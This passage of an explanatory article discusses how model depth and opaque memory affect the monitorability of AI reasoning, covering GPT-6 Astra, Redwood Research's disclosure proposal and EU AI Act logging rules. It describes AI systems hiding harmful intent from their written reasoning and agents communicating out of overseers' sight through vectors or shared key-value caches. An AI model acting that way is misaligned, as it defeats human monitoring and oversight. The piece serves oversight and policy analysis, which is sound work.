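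The study also provides little evidence about the long hidden plans that worry Sheffield and colleagues, because copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any sequential reasoning. The models were small, too.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made the question more urgent. Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's September 2026 system card, report that the model's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside OpenAI has established why. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important factor, and they mention reports that Astra may be a looped transformer.

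OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 6,000 and OpenAI's previous model had 4,000, Astra's depth could be anywhere from 3,000 to 12,000, or 0.75 to 3 times the previous model's. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible.

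Such an increase would be large by past standards. Redwood Research estimates that, if past trends continue, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer can double a model's depth at once by running it through its layers twice.

But monitorability can also fall when depth stays the same. Training could have made Astra's reasoning terser or harder to follow, or made the model better at controlling what it writes. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need depth figures for Astra and its predecessors, calculated the same way, and monitorability results for versions that differ in only one respect.

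### A proposal for disclosure

Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would publish the rough distribution of depth across their general-purpose models, preferably as a multiple of the depth of some open model. The proposal covers all such models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally.

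An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Redwood Research suggests that the evaluator wouldn't need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to tell the evaluator when a company's claims were false.

Since depth is an incomplete guide to communication between agents, companies would ideally also say whether

- their AI systems communicate through vectors instead of text
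- they store shared memories as vectors
- agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches.

A depth figure could easily miss cache sharing between agents. Redwood Research notes that this sharing could allow worrying communication between them while adding only a little depth.

Companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts check it, for instance every six months. The evidence should ideally include tests in which researchers prompt or train a model to do something harmful without revealing it in its written reasoning. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The proposal accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property.

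For an assistant's memory, the question about shared memories is the most useful, and a company could answer it in one word. But it doesn't cover a private memory that one assistant keeps about one user. That memory would show up only in the depth figure, and only if the company counted the whole chain of sessions. A company that measured a single session of the peanut assistant could truthfully report a depth of 5,248. To prevent this, the proposal could ask companies to report how many sessions each figure covers and to state separately whether any opaque state survives the end of a session.

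An auditor would also need to know whether the developer can restore an old state and how long the developer keeps the messages that produced it. Neither a depth figure nor a statement that memories are vectors provides this information.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Redwood's proposal is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act includes a legal duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and help the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise.

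These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that suggests dinners would probably fall outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

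Article 12 refers to events and doesn't mention a model's internal state. The provider of a recruitment assistant could probably comply by logging each application, recommendation and software update. If the assistant also kept an opaque memory of past applicants, the log might record that it rejected someone on 4 June but not the state it used. An investigator could rebuild that state only by replaying everything that had shaped the memory, which the log might not contain. After six months the provider could delete the oldest logs while still using a memory shaped by the events they recorded.
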